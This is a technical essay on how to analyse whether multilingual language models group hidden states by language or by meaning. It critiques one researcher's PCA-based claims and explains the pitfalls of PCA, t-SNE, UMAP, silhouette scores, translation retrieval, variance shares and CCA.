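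Ng first compared the 64 vectors by computing cosine similarity for all 2,016 pairs, after centring the vectors at each layer. Of these pairs, 224 have the same content in different languages, 224 have the same language but different content, and 1,568 share neither. In Qwen3.5-27B, the similarity curves fluctuated wildly up to about layer 5. From about layer 10 to layer 45, translations were on average more similar than sentences in the same language. After that, language differences returned. The other three models followed the same broad pattern.

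The second comparison used PCA at every layer, with the plots aligned and each point's colour showing its language and its shape showing its topic. In the early layers, Ng saw eight tight groups, one for each language. By the middle of the model there were still eight groups, but each contained a single topic in all eight languages. In the last layers, the points were grouped by language again.

This grid is a good design for PCA. It has equal numbers of languages and sentences, so it favours neither grouping by language nor grouping by topic. The languages are also varied enough that shared vocabulary cannot explain much of the similarity between translations. The French sentences lack their accents ("energie", "siecle"), which probably makes French a little more distinct and so works slightly against grouping by topic.

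The choice of topics favours grouping by concept. A recipe instruction, a line of poetry and a statement about contract law differ in genre and style as well as in subject, so the content parts of their vectors are long. Eight sentences about cell biology would have shorter content parts in the same model, and language might then outweigh content in the even comparison. The result therefore reflects the choice of these eight sentences at least as much as it reflects meaning in general.

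### The averages for Qwen3.5-27B

For Qwen3.5-27B, Ng gives average similarities of 0.902 for translations, 0.891 for sentences in the same language and 0.829 for pairs that share neither, and describes them as figures "after centering". They are almost certainly not what centred vectors would give. Centred vectors add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero as well. If all 64 have length 1, this means:

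0 = 64 + 2 × (sum of the cosines of all 2,016 pairs)

The cosines must therefore add up to −32 and average about −0.016, but the published figures average 0.844 when weighted by the number of pairs. Unequal lengths could raise the average for centred vectors, but reaching 0.844 would take something like one enormous vector that points away from all the others. A simpler explanation is that the figures were calculated from the vectors before centring, when they all share a large common part.

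On that reading, the centred values can be estimated. Every sentence occurs equally often within each of the three kinds of pair, so centring lowers all three averages by the same amount, the squared length of the mean vector. For vectors of length 1, this is about 0.846, which leaves an average squared length of 0.154. Subtracting 0.846 from each average and dividing by 0.154 gives approximate cosines of 0.36 for translations, 0.29 for sentences in the same language and −0.11 for the rest. The order is unchanged, but the differences are easier to see without the common part.

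The same figures also give the shares of variance. Write r² for the variance of the remainder in the additive equation. On a grid of eight by eight, the averages satisfy:

b² − (a² + r²)/7 = 0.902 − 0.846

a² − (b² + r²)/7 = 0.891 − 0.846

a² + b² + r² = 0.154

The solution assigns about 44 percent of the variance to content, 38 percent to language and 18 percent to the remainder. Ng writes that in the middle layers "language identity has almost vanished", but these figures give content only a narrow lead and leave a large share to language. The post does not state which layers the averages cover, and if they include the first and last ones, the middle layers alone would favour content more strongly.

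### Does the plot show what the model finds salient?

Under the rule for balanced grids, adding sentences can change whether language or content fills the scatter plot, even though the model and its representations of the original sentences stay the same. This is a counterexample to Ng's description of the plot's geometry as "a direct read-out of what the model finds most salient". Suppose language accounts for 20 percent of the variance at some layer and content for 80 percent, both evenly spread. With 8 languages and 8 sentences, content fills the plot, because language would have to account for more than 50 percent of the variance to do so. With the same languages and 100 sentences, that threshold falls to 6.6 percent, so language fills the plot.

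This matters for the follow-up Ng proposes, a run on FLORES-200 with many more sentences. With 8 languages and all 1,012 sentences, the threshold for evenly spread content falls to 0.7 percent. Language clusters could well appear in the middle layers, and a reader might take them as evidence that the replication failed. Comparing the average distances would be a fairer test of whether the original finding holds.

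The model need not respond to whatever varies most, as Lampinen and colleagues showed with a small network, although the word "salience" also suggests that it does.

Ng's stronger claim is that the middle layers remove language as a concept and the last layers restore it. Language clusters do disappear from the plot, but this does not establish the claim, because language could account for 49 percent of the variance on an evenly spread eight-by-eight grid and still be absent from both axes.

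Language information also cannot vanish completely and then return, because each layer computes its hidden states only from those of the layer before. If the hidden states of a middle layer contained no information about whether the input was Hindi or Japanese, no later layer could separate the two. The information may sit in a few tokens or in directions with little variance, and averaging or projecting may hide it, but the reappearance of language clusters near the output shows that the middle layers still contained it. The data support the more modest claim that language accounts for a smaller share of the variation in the middle layers than at either end.

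Ng also describes language as "nearly orthogonal" to meaning. Showing this requires measuring the angle between the language directions and the content directions in the full space. A plot in which every topic group contains all eight languages is not enough, because a balanced grid makes the language and topic labels statistically independent by design.

### Python and LaTeX

To test whether the pattern extends beyond human languages, Ng expressed 12 topics from physics, mathematics and economics in English, Python code and LaTeX (a notation for typesetting formulas). Kinetic energy, for example, appears as a sentence, as a function that returns `0.5 * m * v ** 2` and as the usual formula. The 36 items make 630 pairs.

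The result was much weaker than for the eight languages. In the first ten layers, the average similarity between items in the same notation peaked above 0.6, while the average for items on the same topic in different notations fell below −0.2. The two averages were equal at around layer 25. The same-topic average was then slightly higher between about layers 27 and 33, and the same-notation average was higher again after layer 52. A slight difference over some seven layers is better described as a tie than as "unambiguous", the word Ng used.

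This grid's design puts topic at a small disadvantage. With three notations and 12 topics, and ignoring the remainder, the curves cross when notation accounts for about 42 percent of the variance, so topic was already somewhat ahead at the crossing. Pairs that shared neither topic nor notation stayed negative throughout, so the vectors were not simply becoming more alike.

Shared symbols may explain part of the convergence. Ng used single-letter variables to keep English words out of the code. The Python function and the formula therefore both contain V and R for Ohm's law, G and r for gravitation, and L and g for the pendulum, although Ng says that the notations have essentially no surface tokens in common. Randomly renaming the variables would show how much of the similarity depends on these letters. Ng also argues that the result counts against translated training data as the source of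 the shared representation, because nobody trained the models to translate between code and formulas. But the models may have seen many textbooks and manuals in which a formula appears next to its explanation or its code.

### Repeating the middle layers

Ng's interest in the middle layers came from an experiment on performance, the only part of the argument that involves changing a model. In *LLM Neuroanatomy*, Ng (2026) describes taking first place on a public leaderboard for open models in 2024 without training anything, by duplicating a block of middle layers so that hidden states pass through it twice. Ng reports that duplicating early or late layers breaks the model, and that the layers worth repeating are "exactly" the ones where topics group across languages. Ng proposes that these layers can process their own output again because they work in a language-independent format and produce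 outputs similar to their inputs.

Others have found a similar preference for the middle layers, though the match is far from exact. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) repeated and removed every possible block of layers in the 36-layer Qwen3-8B and measured accuracy on exam questions from six fields. Repeating layers 18 to 22 improved accuracy most. Accuracy collapsed for blocks that included layers from both before and after layer 6. Removing layers past layer 25 did little harm. The researchers found the same two boundaries when they compared the word predictions read from each layer, but they describe the agreement as correlational.

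In *Similarity of neural networks representations*, Nicolini (2026) compared Ng's results for Qwen3.6-27B with a map of which layers have similar internal geometry. Layers 19 to 49 formed one large block. Of the 25 duplications that most improved a mathematics score, 13 lay entirely inside it. That is about twice what chance would give, since just under a quarter of all possible blocks lie there. However, many of the 25 overlap, so they are not independent evidence. Another ten began around layers 5 to 10 and ended around layers 15 to 20, across or near the early boundary, where Ng's explanation predicts a mismatch.

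Some models do not benefit from plain repetition. Lys and colleagues ran blocks of layers in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, three times and tried every start and end point. Accuracy on a pronoun-resolution test fell in every case. It rose only when they averaged the repeated hidden states with the originals, and the best result was an increase from 68.75 to 69.53 percent, with an uncertainty of about 1.3 points. The best block was again near the middle, at layers 10 to 13.

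Neither of the two layer maps compared languages. Nicolini used English mathematics and philosophy questions, yet took the stable middle block as support for Ng's language-independent layers. The same evidence has a simpler explanation. If each middle layer changes the hidden state only slightly, running some of them twice moves it only a little further in a direction the next layers can handle. This would also be true of a model trained only on English. Deciding between the explanations would require comparing the layers that tolerate repetition with the layers where translations are closest, within one model and ideally alongside a model trained on only one language.

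## Projecting with t-SNE and UMAP

t-SNE and UMAP draw maps in which points that are neighbours in the full space stay neighbours in the plane. They do not look for the directions with the most variance, so they can reveal a grouping that PCA hides. In the earlier example with 8 languages and 100 sentences, language made up 20 percent of the variance and filled the PCA plot, although every sentence's closest neighbours were its own translations. A map of neighbours could show those translations together. But both methods distort distances, and with translated sentences a single setting can decide whether the islands on the map are languages or meanings.

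### How t-SNE works

t-SNE, which van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) introduced in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, first turns distances into probabilities. If x_i is the vector of sentence i, the probability of sentence j as its neighbour is:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖x_j − x_i‖² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(−‖x_k − x_i‖² / 2σ_i²)

The width σ_i controls how fast the probability falls with distance. t-SNE sets a separate width for each sentence so that all sentences have the same perplexity. Perplexity is 2^H, where H is the entropy of the probabilities in bits, and it works as an effective number of neighbours. Ten equally likely neighbours give a perplexity of 10, while two with probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 give about 1.8. The user chooses the perplexity, and 30 is a common default.

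For n sentences, t-SNE then averages the two directions, so that each pair has one value:

p_ij = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

If y_i is the position of sentence i in the plane, the matching probability on the map is:

q_ij = (1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²)⁻¹ / Σ_{k≠l} (1 + ‖y_k − y_l‖²)⁻¹

This second formula falls off much more slowly with distance than the first, so pairs that are moderately far apart in the full space can end up far apart on the map. This relieves the crowding described earlier, where PCA had to draw four of eight equally distant groups on top of each other. t-SNE can draw all eight as separate clusters, but it doesn't preserve the true distances.

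Finally, t-SNE moves the points to minimise the mismatch between the two sets of probabilities, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

loss = Σ_{i≠j} p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij)

Each term is weighted by p_ij, so separating two true neighbours raises the loss much more than placing two points side by side when they are far apart in the original space. The loss has many local minima, so the starting positions affect where clusters end up, and a random start can give a different arrangement for each seed.

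### How UMAP differs

Leland McInnes and colleagues presented UMAP in *UMAP* (2018). It begins by linking each point to a fixed number k of nearest neighbours, usually 15. The link from i to j has this weight:

w(j|i) = exp(−(d_ij − ρ_i) / σ_i)

Here d_ij is the distance between the points and ρ_i is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour, so the nearest neighbour always has a weight of 1. UMAP combines the weights in the two directions and arranges the points so that links pull neighbours together while randomly chosen pairs push each other apart. Another setting, the minimum distance, controls how tightly neighbours can pack on the map. Lowering it makes the clumps denser and the gaps more striking, even though the data are unchanged.

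The review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) describes t-SNE and UMAP as balancing attraction and repulsion between points. UMAP's attraction is stronger, which makes its clusters more compact. In the review's maps of 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, UMAP separated the large topics more clearly, while t-SNE brought out subtopics, such as individual countries. PCA blurred the topics together, and its first two axes captured under 7 percent of the variance.

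### Reading the map

The maps are most reliable for showing which points are near each other. De Bodt and colleagues compared six methods on four data sets, and t-SNE preserved the largest share of each point's ten nearest neighbours. PCA and a related method designed to preserve distances had the highest correlation between distances in the full space and distances on the map.

In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that the two methods are suited to finding neighbours and clusters, but not to comparing distances or densities, or judging how well labelled classes separate. The last of these matters most for multilingual models, since readers of a plot coloured by language will tend to judge how well the languages separate. t-SNE and UMAP can show that languages mix, but they exaggerate the gap between languages that do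 not.

Distances between islands mean little. If the French island lies beside the Spanish one and far from the Hindi one, this may be due to the starting positions. The area of an island is also unreliable, because t-SNE adjusts σ_i to the local density. If a model barely distinguishes the sentences of a rare language, their vectors will be tightly packed, but on the map they could still take up as much room as the English sentences. Repulsion and the minimum distance both affect the empty space between islands, so it does not measure a gap either. De Bodt and colleagues mention that a person with parents from two continents may appear inside one ancestry cluster on a genetic map instead of between the two. A sentence that mixes English and Hindi could likewise land inside one language's island.

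These warnings are old, and researchers often ignore them. Distill's *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* tried to prevent common misreadings in 2016. Jeon and colleagues examined 136 papers on visual analysis, of which 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP. They found that the pattern of misuse persisted even when they excluded papers published before such guides appeared. More than 40 percent of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method, and nearly all the papers they examined left out the settings. Three of the 12 practitioners they interviewed used UMAP partly because reviewers might criticise another method.

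### Sharp islands from weak differences

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) that even a perfectly clustered map does not show how strong the clusters are in the original data. This is because adding the same amount C to every squared distance in the first formula multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator by exp(−C / 2σ_i²). The factor cancels, so the map stays the same.

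For hidden states, this means that t-SNE cannot show whether content or language is dominant. Suppose content accounts for 4 percent of the variance, language for 1 percent, and noise unique to each vector for the other 95 percent. In a space of several thousand dimensions, the noise adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance, so t-SNE would draw nearly the same content islands as it would without noise. This makes t-SNE useful for finding a faint pattern but misleading about its size. Adding the same amount to every squared distance can change UMAP's output, but Bergam and colleagues found that its clusters looked much the same afterwards.

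They also found that a map can hide real clusters. They took 400 points that formed two clear clusters in 2,000 dimensions and added one point at the overall mean. The clusters disappeared from the t-SNE map. In so many dimensions, the mean is closer to most points than they are to each other, so it became the nearest neighbour of nearly all of them. Researchers should therefore not add language means to the data before fitting t-SNE, even if they want to mark them on the plot. A single such point affected UMAP less, although several could still change the shape of its clusters.

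The two critiques seem to disagree about outliers. Jeon and colleagues, citing a user study, list outlier detection among the tasks that suit t-SNE. Bergam and colleagues proved a limit on how far t-SNE can place any one point from the rest. They also showed that it mixed 50 fraudulent accounts in with 5,000 ordinary ones, while PCA mostly separated the two groups. The proof is more relevant to hidden states than the user study. A faulty vector, such as one that includes an abnormally large first token, may be hard to spot inside an island of points, so it is safer to look for it in the vector lengths or a PCA plot.

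### Eight languages, seven translations

In a grid of 8 languages, each sentence has 7 translations. If a sentence had 30 equally weighted neighbours, at least 23 of them would not be translations of it. t-SNE weights neighbours unequally, so the actual shares depend on the distances.

Take 8 languages and five topics with 20 sentences each. Suppose the squared distance from a sentence is:

- 10 to each of its 7 translations;
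- 11 to each of the 19 other sentences on its topic in its own language;
- 15 to each of the 80 sentences on other topics in its own language;
- 21 or 25 to sentences that differ in both language and content.

Every sentence is closest to its translations, and content accounts for about 62 percent of the variance. Solving for the width σ_i that gives each perplexity produces these weights:

| Perplexity | Weight on translations | Weight on other sentences in the same language |
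|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92% | 8% |
| 15 | 77% | 23% |
| 30 | 46% | 54% |
| 50 | 34% | 65% |

At a perplexity of 10, nearly all the attraction is between translations, which favours content islands. For the same vectors at a perplexity of 50, about two thirds of the attraction is between sentences in the same language, which favours language islands. The exact layout also depends on repulsion and the starting positions. But the map can switch from content islands to language islands just because each sentence has 99 other sentences in its own language and only 7 translations.

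A high perplexity does less harm when translations are much closer than everything else. In the grid where language accounts for 20 percent of the variance and evenly spread content for 80 percent, translations keep about 79 percent of the weight even at a perplexity of 30. The setting matters most when translations and other sentences are at similar distances, which is also when researchers are most likely to rely on the plot. UMAP has the same problem, because with the usual 15 neighbours, at least half of a sentence's links must go to sentences that are not its translations.

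In *High-Dimensional Interlingual Representations of Large Language Models*, Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2025) applied t-SNE to 997 FLORES-200 sentences, each in 31 languages. They saw consistent trends at perplexities of 5, 15, 30 and 50. In Aya Expanse, an 8-billion-parameter multilingual model, language groups barely overlapped at layers 0 and 32. At layer 16, some groups overlapped, including English and Russian with Indonesian, and Chinese with French, while others stayed separate.

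This result is more convincing than a single plot because it holds across perplexities. But as with the earlier Finnish-English plots, overlapping clouds do not show that translations lie near each other. Wilie and colleagues followed the plots with scores based on neighbours in the full space.

### A routine for translated sentences

A sensible set of t-SNE maps includes one with a perplexity below the number of translations of each sentence and at least one with a perplexity well above it. With 8 languages, perplexities of 5, 15, 30 and 50 would do. If the maps cluster sentences by content at low perplexity and by language at high perplexity, neither map is wrong, because each sentence is closest to its translations and next closest to other sentences in its own language. With UMAP, researchers can vary the number of neighbours in the same way and keep the minimum distance fixed.

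Each setting needs several random seeds. Many programs start t-SNE from a PCA plot, which gives a better overall layout than a random start but can make every seed produce almost the same map. Similar maps are then not evidence of stability, so at least some runs should start from random positions.

Researchers who want to compare conditions, such as the same vectors before and after removing language differences, should fit them together. Standard t-SNE doesn't learn a rule for placing new points, so separate fits don't share coordinates. But in a joint fit, each sentence may have its own altered copy as a close neighbour, which takes up part of the neighbourhood set by the perplexity. An alternative is a version of UMAP that learns a rule for placing new points. *Ptolemy* (2026), which describes a tool for mapping data analyses, uses one with a fixed set of reference points so that an analysis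 appears in the same place each time.

A joint fit is less helpful for comparing layers, since each layer may form its own cluster. It also makes little sense for separately trained models, because their coordinates do not correspond. Zeng, Feng and Frank (2026), in *Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM*, show UMAP plots of token vectors from several small English-Spanish models, and describe more overlap between the languages in models whose training text switched between them more often. Each plot comes from a separately trained model, so part of the difference could come from the UMAP fits. A more reliable comparison would count how many of a token's nearest neighbours in each model's full space belong to the other language.

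Researchers should show the same map twice, coloured once by language and once by content. If the map is coloured only by language, readers can see where languages mix but not whether neighbouring points are translations or unrelated sentences. A hundred sentences are too many to give each its own colour, but researchers can colour by topic and draw lines between the translations of about ten randomly chosen sentences. The caption should give the perplexity or number of neighbours, the minimum distance, the starting positions, the seeds and the software version. De Bodt and colleagues also advise removing the axis ticks, because ticks make distances look measurable, and testing any apparent pattern outside the two-dimensional map.

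### Three projections of the same questions

In *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, Shao, Wang and Fang (2026) applied PCA, t-SNE and UMAP to the same hidden states. They used school mathematics problems from GSM8K and logic problems from three other datasets. GPT-4 translated the English problems into Chinese, French, Spanish and Hindi. For each problem, they took the hidden state at the last input position in two chat models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct, and plotted every layer.

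All three methods gave broadly similar results. Points grouped by language near the input and the output, and the languages mixed in the middle layers. Shao and colleagues interpret this to mean that early layers turn language into concepts, middle layers carry out reasoning, and late layers turn the result back into language.

Agreement between PCA, t-SNE and UMAP makes it unlikely that the distortions of one algorithm created the whole pattern, because PCA shows directions with a lot of variance while the other two show neighbours. Mixing on the PCA plots also addresses the worry that t-SNE hid real language clusters, and language groups on those plots address the worry that t-SNE invented clusters. But t-SNE and UMAP are too similar to count as two independent confirmations, and they may be less independent of PCA than they look if the software started from a PCA layout. Shao and colleagues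 do not report the perplexity, number of neighbours or seeds.

Even when all three plots match, they do not show that language is dominant in the early and late layers. With 5 languages and, say, 1,000 questions whose content varies evenly, language can define the first PCA axis while accounting for only about 0.4 percent of the variance, and t-SNE can produce sharply separated clusters from differences just as small.

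The mixing in the middle is also ambiguous. With five languages, each question has only four translations, so at ordinary settings many of its neighbours must be other questions. Shao and colleagues describe how the languages mix on the maps, but not whether the nearest points are translations. Using the last position may add to the mixing if many answers begin similarly.

Their cosine similarities, which they calculated in the full space, are better evidence. For one set of logic problems, the average similarity between the English and Chinese versions of a problem rose from 0.58 at the first layer to 0.85 at the thirteenth, then fell to 0.36 at the last. The similarity between different problems in the same language fell towards the middle layers and rose again near the output. However, the researchers had moved the answer options in front of the question to make the similarities "more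 pronounced", so the size of the effect depends partly on the layout of the input.

All three projections also use the same machine translations and the same choice of token, so repeating one of them with professional translations, or with an average over all tokens, would be a stronger test than adding a fourth.

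## Scoring the grouping in the full space

Researchers can also score the grouping from the full vectors, before any projection. The common scores can disagree about the same vectors because some compare the size of language and content differences, while others only check whether translations correspond. Studies often omit the level each score would reach by chance.

The two versions of the earlier grid of two languages and two sentences show how the scores differ.

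| Score | Language ±3, content ±1 | Language ±1, content ±3 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the translation | 6 | 2 |
| Distance to the other sentence in the same language | 2 | 6 |
| Share of variance: language | 90% | 10% |
| Share of variance: content | 10% | 90% |
| Silhouette score, grouped by language | 0.68 | −0.31 |
| Silhouette score, grouped by content | −0.31 | 0.68 |
| Translations retrieved from the other language | 100% | 100% |

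Retrieval is perfect in both versions, so it can't show whether language or content is dominant.

### Comparing pairs of sentences

The most direct score, which dnhkng used, is the average similarity of translations, of sentences in the same language, and of pairs that share neither language nor content. The unrelated pairs serve as a baseline. Language contributes to the vectors if sentences in the same language are more similar than the baseline, and content contributes if translations are. Comparing translations with same-language sentences shows which contributes more.

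The averages for each kind of pair must stay separate because some kinds can have far more pairs than others. With 997 sentences in each of 2 languages, there are 997 translation pairs and 993,012 same-language pairs.

In *Steering beyond Language*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with 1,500 FLORES+ sentences in 18 languages. They prompted Llama-2-7B to condense each sentence into one word and took the last token's vector at the output layer. They then compared each sentence with a translation and with a different sentence in its own language, chosen with length in mind. The same-language sentence was closer in 36.2 percent of comparisons, where 50 percent would be an even split. The average cosine distance to the translation was 85.6 percent of the distance to the same-language sentence.

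Lin and colleagues stress how narrow this difference is and conclude that language identity can interfere with meaning. But content still has a larger effect than language in their figures. For vectors of length 1, cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance, so the averages relate directly to the variance. If the comparisons covered all languages evenly, language accounts for at most about 81 percent as much variance as content. The prompt asked for a summary of the meaning, which probably increased the effect of content.

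Their t-SNE map of eight languages nevertheless shows clear language clusters. This is unsurprising, because the map contains only 7 translations of each sentence but 1,499 other sentences in that sentence's language.

### Retrieving translations

Retrieval tests whether a sentence's nearest neighbour in another language is its translation. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) reports the share of correct matches as precision at 1 and computes it in both directions because Hindi-to-Japanese and Japanese-to-Hindi scores can differ.

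A random guess among C candidate sentences is correct with probability 1/C, which is 12.5 percent for 8 sentences and 0.1 percent for 1,012. *MEXA* (2024), which scores how well other languages align with English, uses only 100 sentences per language because a high score by chance is very unlikely. Chance is indeed only 1 percent, but finding a translation among 100 candidates is still easier than among 1,012, so retrieval scores are comparable only when the number of candidates is the same.

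Retrieval was perfect in both versions of the small grid because all the candidates were in one language, so the language difference added the same amount to every squared distance and did not affect the ranking. If the candidates include all the other sentences in every language, retrieval depends on whether the difference in language or meaning is larger. It falls to zero in the version where language contributes ±3, because each sentence's nearest neighbour is the other sentence in its own language.

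The language difference can also disturb the ranking within one language if it is not at right angles to the content differences. A Japanese sentence whose content part happens to offset the shift from Hindi to Japanese will be close to many Hindi sentences, whatever they mean. Such a sentence is called a hub. A common correction, cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS), lowers the score of sentences that are close to everything:

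CSLS(s, t) = 2 cos(s, t) − r(s) − r(t)

Here r(s) is the average cosine between sentence s and its k nearest neighbours in the other language, and r(t) is the same average for t. Suppose a Hindi sentence has a cosine of 0.80 with its translation and 0.82 with a hub, so plain retrieval picks the hub. If r is 0.60 for the translation and 0.75 for the hub, their corrected scores are 1.00 − r(s) and 0.89 − r(s), so the translation now ranks first. *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni* (2026), a study of training on text that mixes languages, uses this correction with k = 10 and averages the two directions. *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* (2026) describes variants that take a pair's cosine and either subtract the average for its nearest neighbours or divide by it.

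### The silhouette score

The silhouette score measures how well a given grouping fits the vectors. For each sentence, d_in is its average distance to the other members of its group. Its average distance to each other group is also computed, and d_out is the smallest of these averages. The sentence's score is:

s = (d_out − d_in) / max(d_in, d_out)

The score for the whole grouping is the average over all sentences. It is near 1 for tight, separate groups and negative if sentences tend to be closer to another group than to their own. In high-dimensional noise, all distances are about equal, so the score is close to zero.

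In the small grid where content contributes ±3, the Hindi photosynthesis sentence is 2 away from its translation, so d_in is 2 when sentences are grouped by content. Its distances to the two cooking sentences are 6 and 6.32, so d_out is 6.16 and the score is 4.16/6.16 = 0.68. When sentences are grouped by language, d_in is 6, d_out is the average of 2 and 6.32, and the score is −0.31.

In *LASA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculated both scores at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the same queries in several languages. The language score was high near the input and output and low in between, while the content score showed the opposite pattern. They found similar curves in four Qwen models, and Llama's curves hardly changed when they replaced GPT-4o's translations with those from Google Translate or Meta's NLLB. For safety training, they used the layer where the gap between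 the two scores was largest.

The content score usually falls as researchers add sentences, because d_out depends on the nearest other group. With eight sentences on very different topics, even the nearest group is far away. Many sentences in a set of a thousand will have a close match, so d_out shrinks even though the translations are as close together as before.

Adding one sentence to the small grid is enough to show this. Suppose it is another sentence about biology, with a content part of +2 where photosynthesis has +3:

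| | Two sentences | Three sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouette score, grouped by content | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Silhouette score, grouped by language | −0.31 | −0.03 |
| Share of variance: content | 90% | 87% |

The content score falls almost to zero, although none of the original vectors moved and content still accounts for nearly all the variance. The photosynthesis sentences are now closer to the new biology sentences than to their translations.

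The language score rises for a different reason. A sentence's average distance to another language includes the short distance to its own translation. With two sentences, that short distance has half the weight in the average, with three a third, and with a thousand almost none.

The layer at which the content score first exceeds the language score therefore depends partly on the grid's design. Adding sentences can move this crossing deeper into the model or remove it. Comparing layers or models on the same sentences is safer, because the design affects them all. Researchers can also recompute both scores on random subsets of 8, 50 and 500 sentences to see how far the crossing moves.

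### Dividing the variance

The additive equation gives a score that depends less on the nearest sentence. On a balanced grid, the variances of the language parts, the content parts and the remainders add up exactly to the total variance, so each accounts for a definite share of it, called eta squared.

These shares are not zero in pure noise. After centring, n vectors can vary in n − 1 independent ways. The means of k groups take up k − 1 of these, and noise spreads its variance evenly over all of them. A factor with k groups therefore gets, on average:

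(k − 1) / (n − 1)

| Grid | Language by chance | Content by chance | Remainder by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 languages, 8 sentences | 11% | 11% | 78% |
| 10 languages, 100 sentences | 0.9% | 9.9% | 89% |
| 2 languages, 997 sentences | 0.05% | 50% | 50% |

With two languages, content accounts for half the variance even if the vectors are random. The content part is the average of only two vectors, and the average of two unrelated random vectors keeps half their variance. A content share of 50 percent in a study of English and Finnish is therefore no better than chance.

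To correct for chance, researchers can divide the remainder's share by (L − 1)(C − 1), the number of independent ways it can vary, multiply by k − 1, and subtract the result from the factor's share. For Qwen3.5-27B, the estimate from dnhkng's averages was 44 percent for content, 38 percent for language and 18 percent for the remainder. The correction subtracts 7 × 18/49, or about 2.6 points, from both content and language, leaving 41 and 35 percent. Both are still far above zero, and content's lead is unchanged. But in a grid with 2 languages and 997 sentences, if content had 60 percent and the remainder had 30, the correction would halve content's share to 30 percent.

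The same calculation works for any number derived from the vectors. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) applied it to several geometric statistics in three multilingual models. In layer 8 of mDeBERTa, language accounted for 75.7 percent of the variance in angular dispersion, a measure of how widely vectors spread in direction. An analysis that pools such a statistic across languages may therefore mostly be comparing languages. According to the paper, a variance share describes how the variance is distributed but doesn't explain why.

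The chance level is less obvious when researchers count how many sentences lie nearest to their own language mean, as Martins and Dunn did. With three languages, it can exceed 33 percent because each sentence contributes to its own language's mean and pulls it closer. In pure noise with 8 sentences per language, the expected squared distance from a sentence to its own language mean is 7/8 of a vector's variance, compared with 9/8 for any other language mean. In thousands of dimensions, random fluctuations are too small to close that gap, so nearly every sentence would lie nearest to its own mean even in noise. Martins and Dunn's data set was large enough to avoid this problem. In a small grid, researchers should leave each sentence out of the mean they compare it with.

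### Shuffled translations and untrained models

Researchers can measure the chance level of a score by shuffling the data instead of deriving it. They keep the English sentences in order, put the Finnish ones in random order, and compute the score as if the mismatched pairs were translations. With more languages, they shuffle the sentences separately within each language. This leaves every language mean unchanged, so it tests only for shared content. They can test for language by shuffling the language labels among the translations of each sentence.

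Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, turn this into a general procedure. If m of K shuffles score at least as high as the real pairing, the p-value is:

p = (1 + m) / (K + 1)

With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible value is 1/201, or about 0.005. They also rescale the score so that zero means no more than chance:

calibrated score = (score − τ) / (maximum − τ)

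Here τ is the threshold that a score would exceed by chance only 5 percent of the time, and any score below it counts as zero. If translations have an average cosine of 0.95 at one layer, where τ is 0.90, and 0.70 at another, where τ is 0.40, the calibrated score is 0.5 at both. Judged by the raw averages alone, the match would look much closer at the first layer.

Picking the best layer inflates a score, because the highest of 33 chance values is higher than a typical one. The remedy is to apply each shuffle to all layers at once, keep the highest score from each shuffle, and compare the real maximum with these scores.

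The choice of shuffle also determines what a positive result means. A shuffle across the whole data set breaks up topics as well as translations, so vectors that group only by topic would also give a positive result. Shuffling within each topic tests whether translations match more closely than other sentences on the same topic.

Correcting for chance can change a conclusion. Gröger and colleagues re-examined evidence that language and vision models represent the world more similarly as they improve. After the correction, the correlation between one similarity score and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a score based on shared nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Such scores have a low chance level of k/(n − 1) for k neighbours among n items, or about 1 percent for 10 neighbours among 1,024 items.

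Shuffling can't show why translations match. Shared names and numerals, or similar lengths, would also make real pairs score higher than shuffled ones. An untrained model helps separate these causes from shared meaning. It has the same tokeniser and architecture but random parameters, so it has learned nothing about meaning. Any advantage translations have in it must come from the text and the way the model processes it. The control is imperfect, since training may strengthen or weaken the effect of a shared name, but the advantage should at least be clearly larger in the trained model.

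### Canonical correlation

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) tests whether translations vary together across two languages, even if their vectors are far apart. It is SVCCA, the score that Kudugunta and colleagues used, without the first step of discarding directions with little variance. It takes one table of vectors per language, with translations in matching rows, and averages the correlations between the pairs of directions that match best. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) gives the formula for another variant, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA):

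PWCCA = Σ α_i ρ_i, with Σ α_i = 1

Here ρ_i is the correlation for the i-th pair of directions, and the weight α_i is larger for directions that account for more of the original vectors.

As *Cross-lingual Similarity of Multilingual Representations Revisited* (2022) explains, CCA and SVCCA scores do not change under any invertible linear transformation of either table. Shifting, rotating or stretching all the Finnish vectors would give the same score. (PWCCA keeps the same correlations, but its weights can change.) A high score therefore means that the vectors in one language predict those in the other. It does not show whether language dominates the grouping.

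The correlations CCA finds by chance depend on the number of sentence pairs. If the vectors have d dimensions and there are n pairs, the squared correlations in pure noise average about d/n. With 20,000 pairs and 2,048 dimensions, that is 0.10, or correlations of around 0.3. With only 997 pairs, there are more dimensions than pairs, so CCA can find a perfect correlation between any two sets of random vectors.

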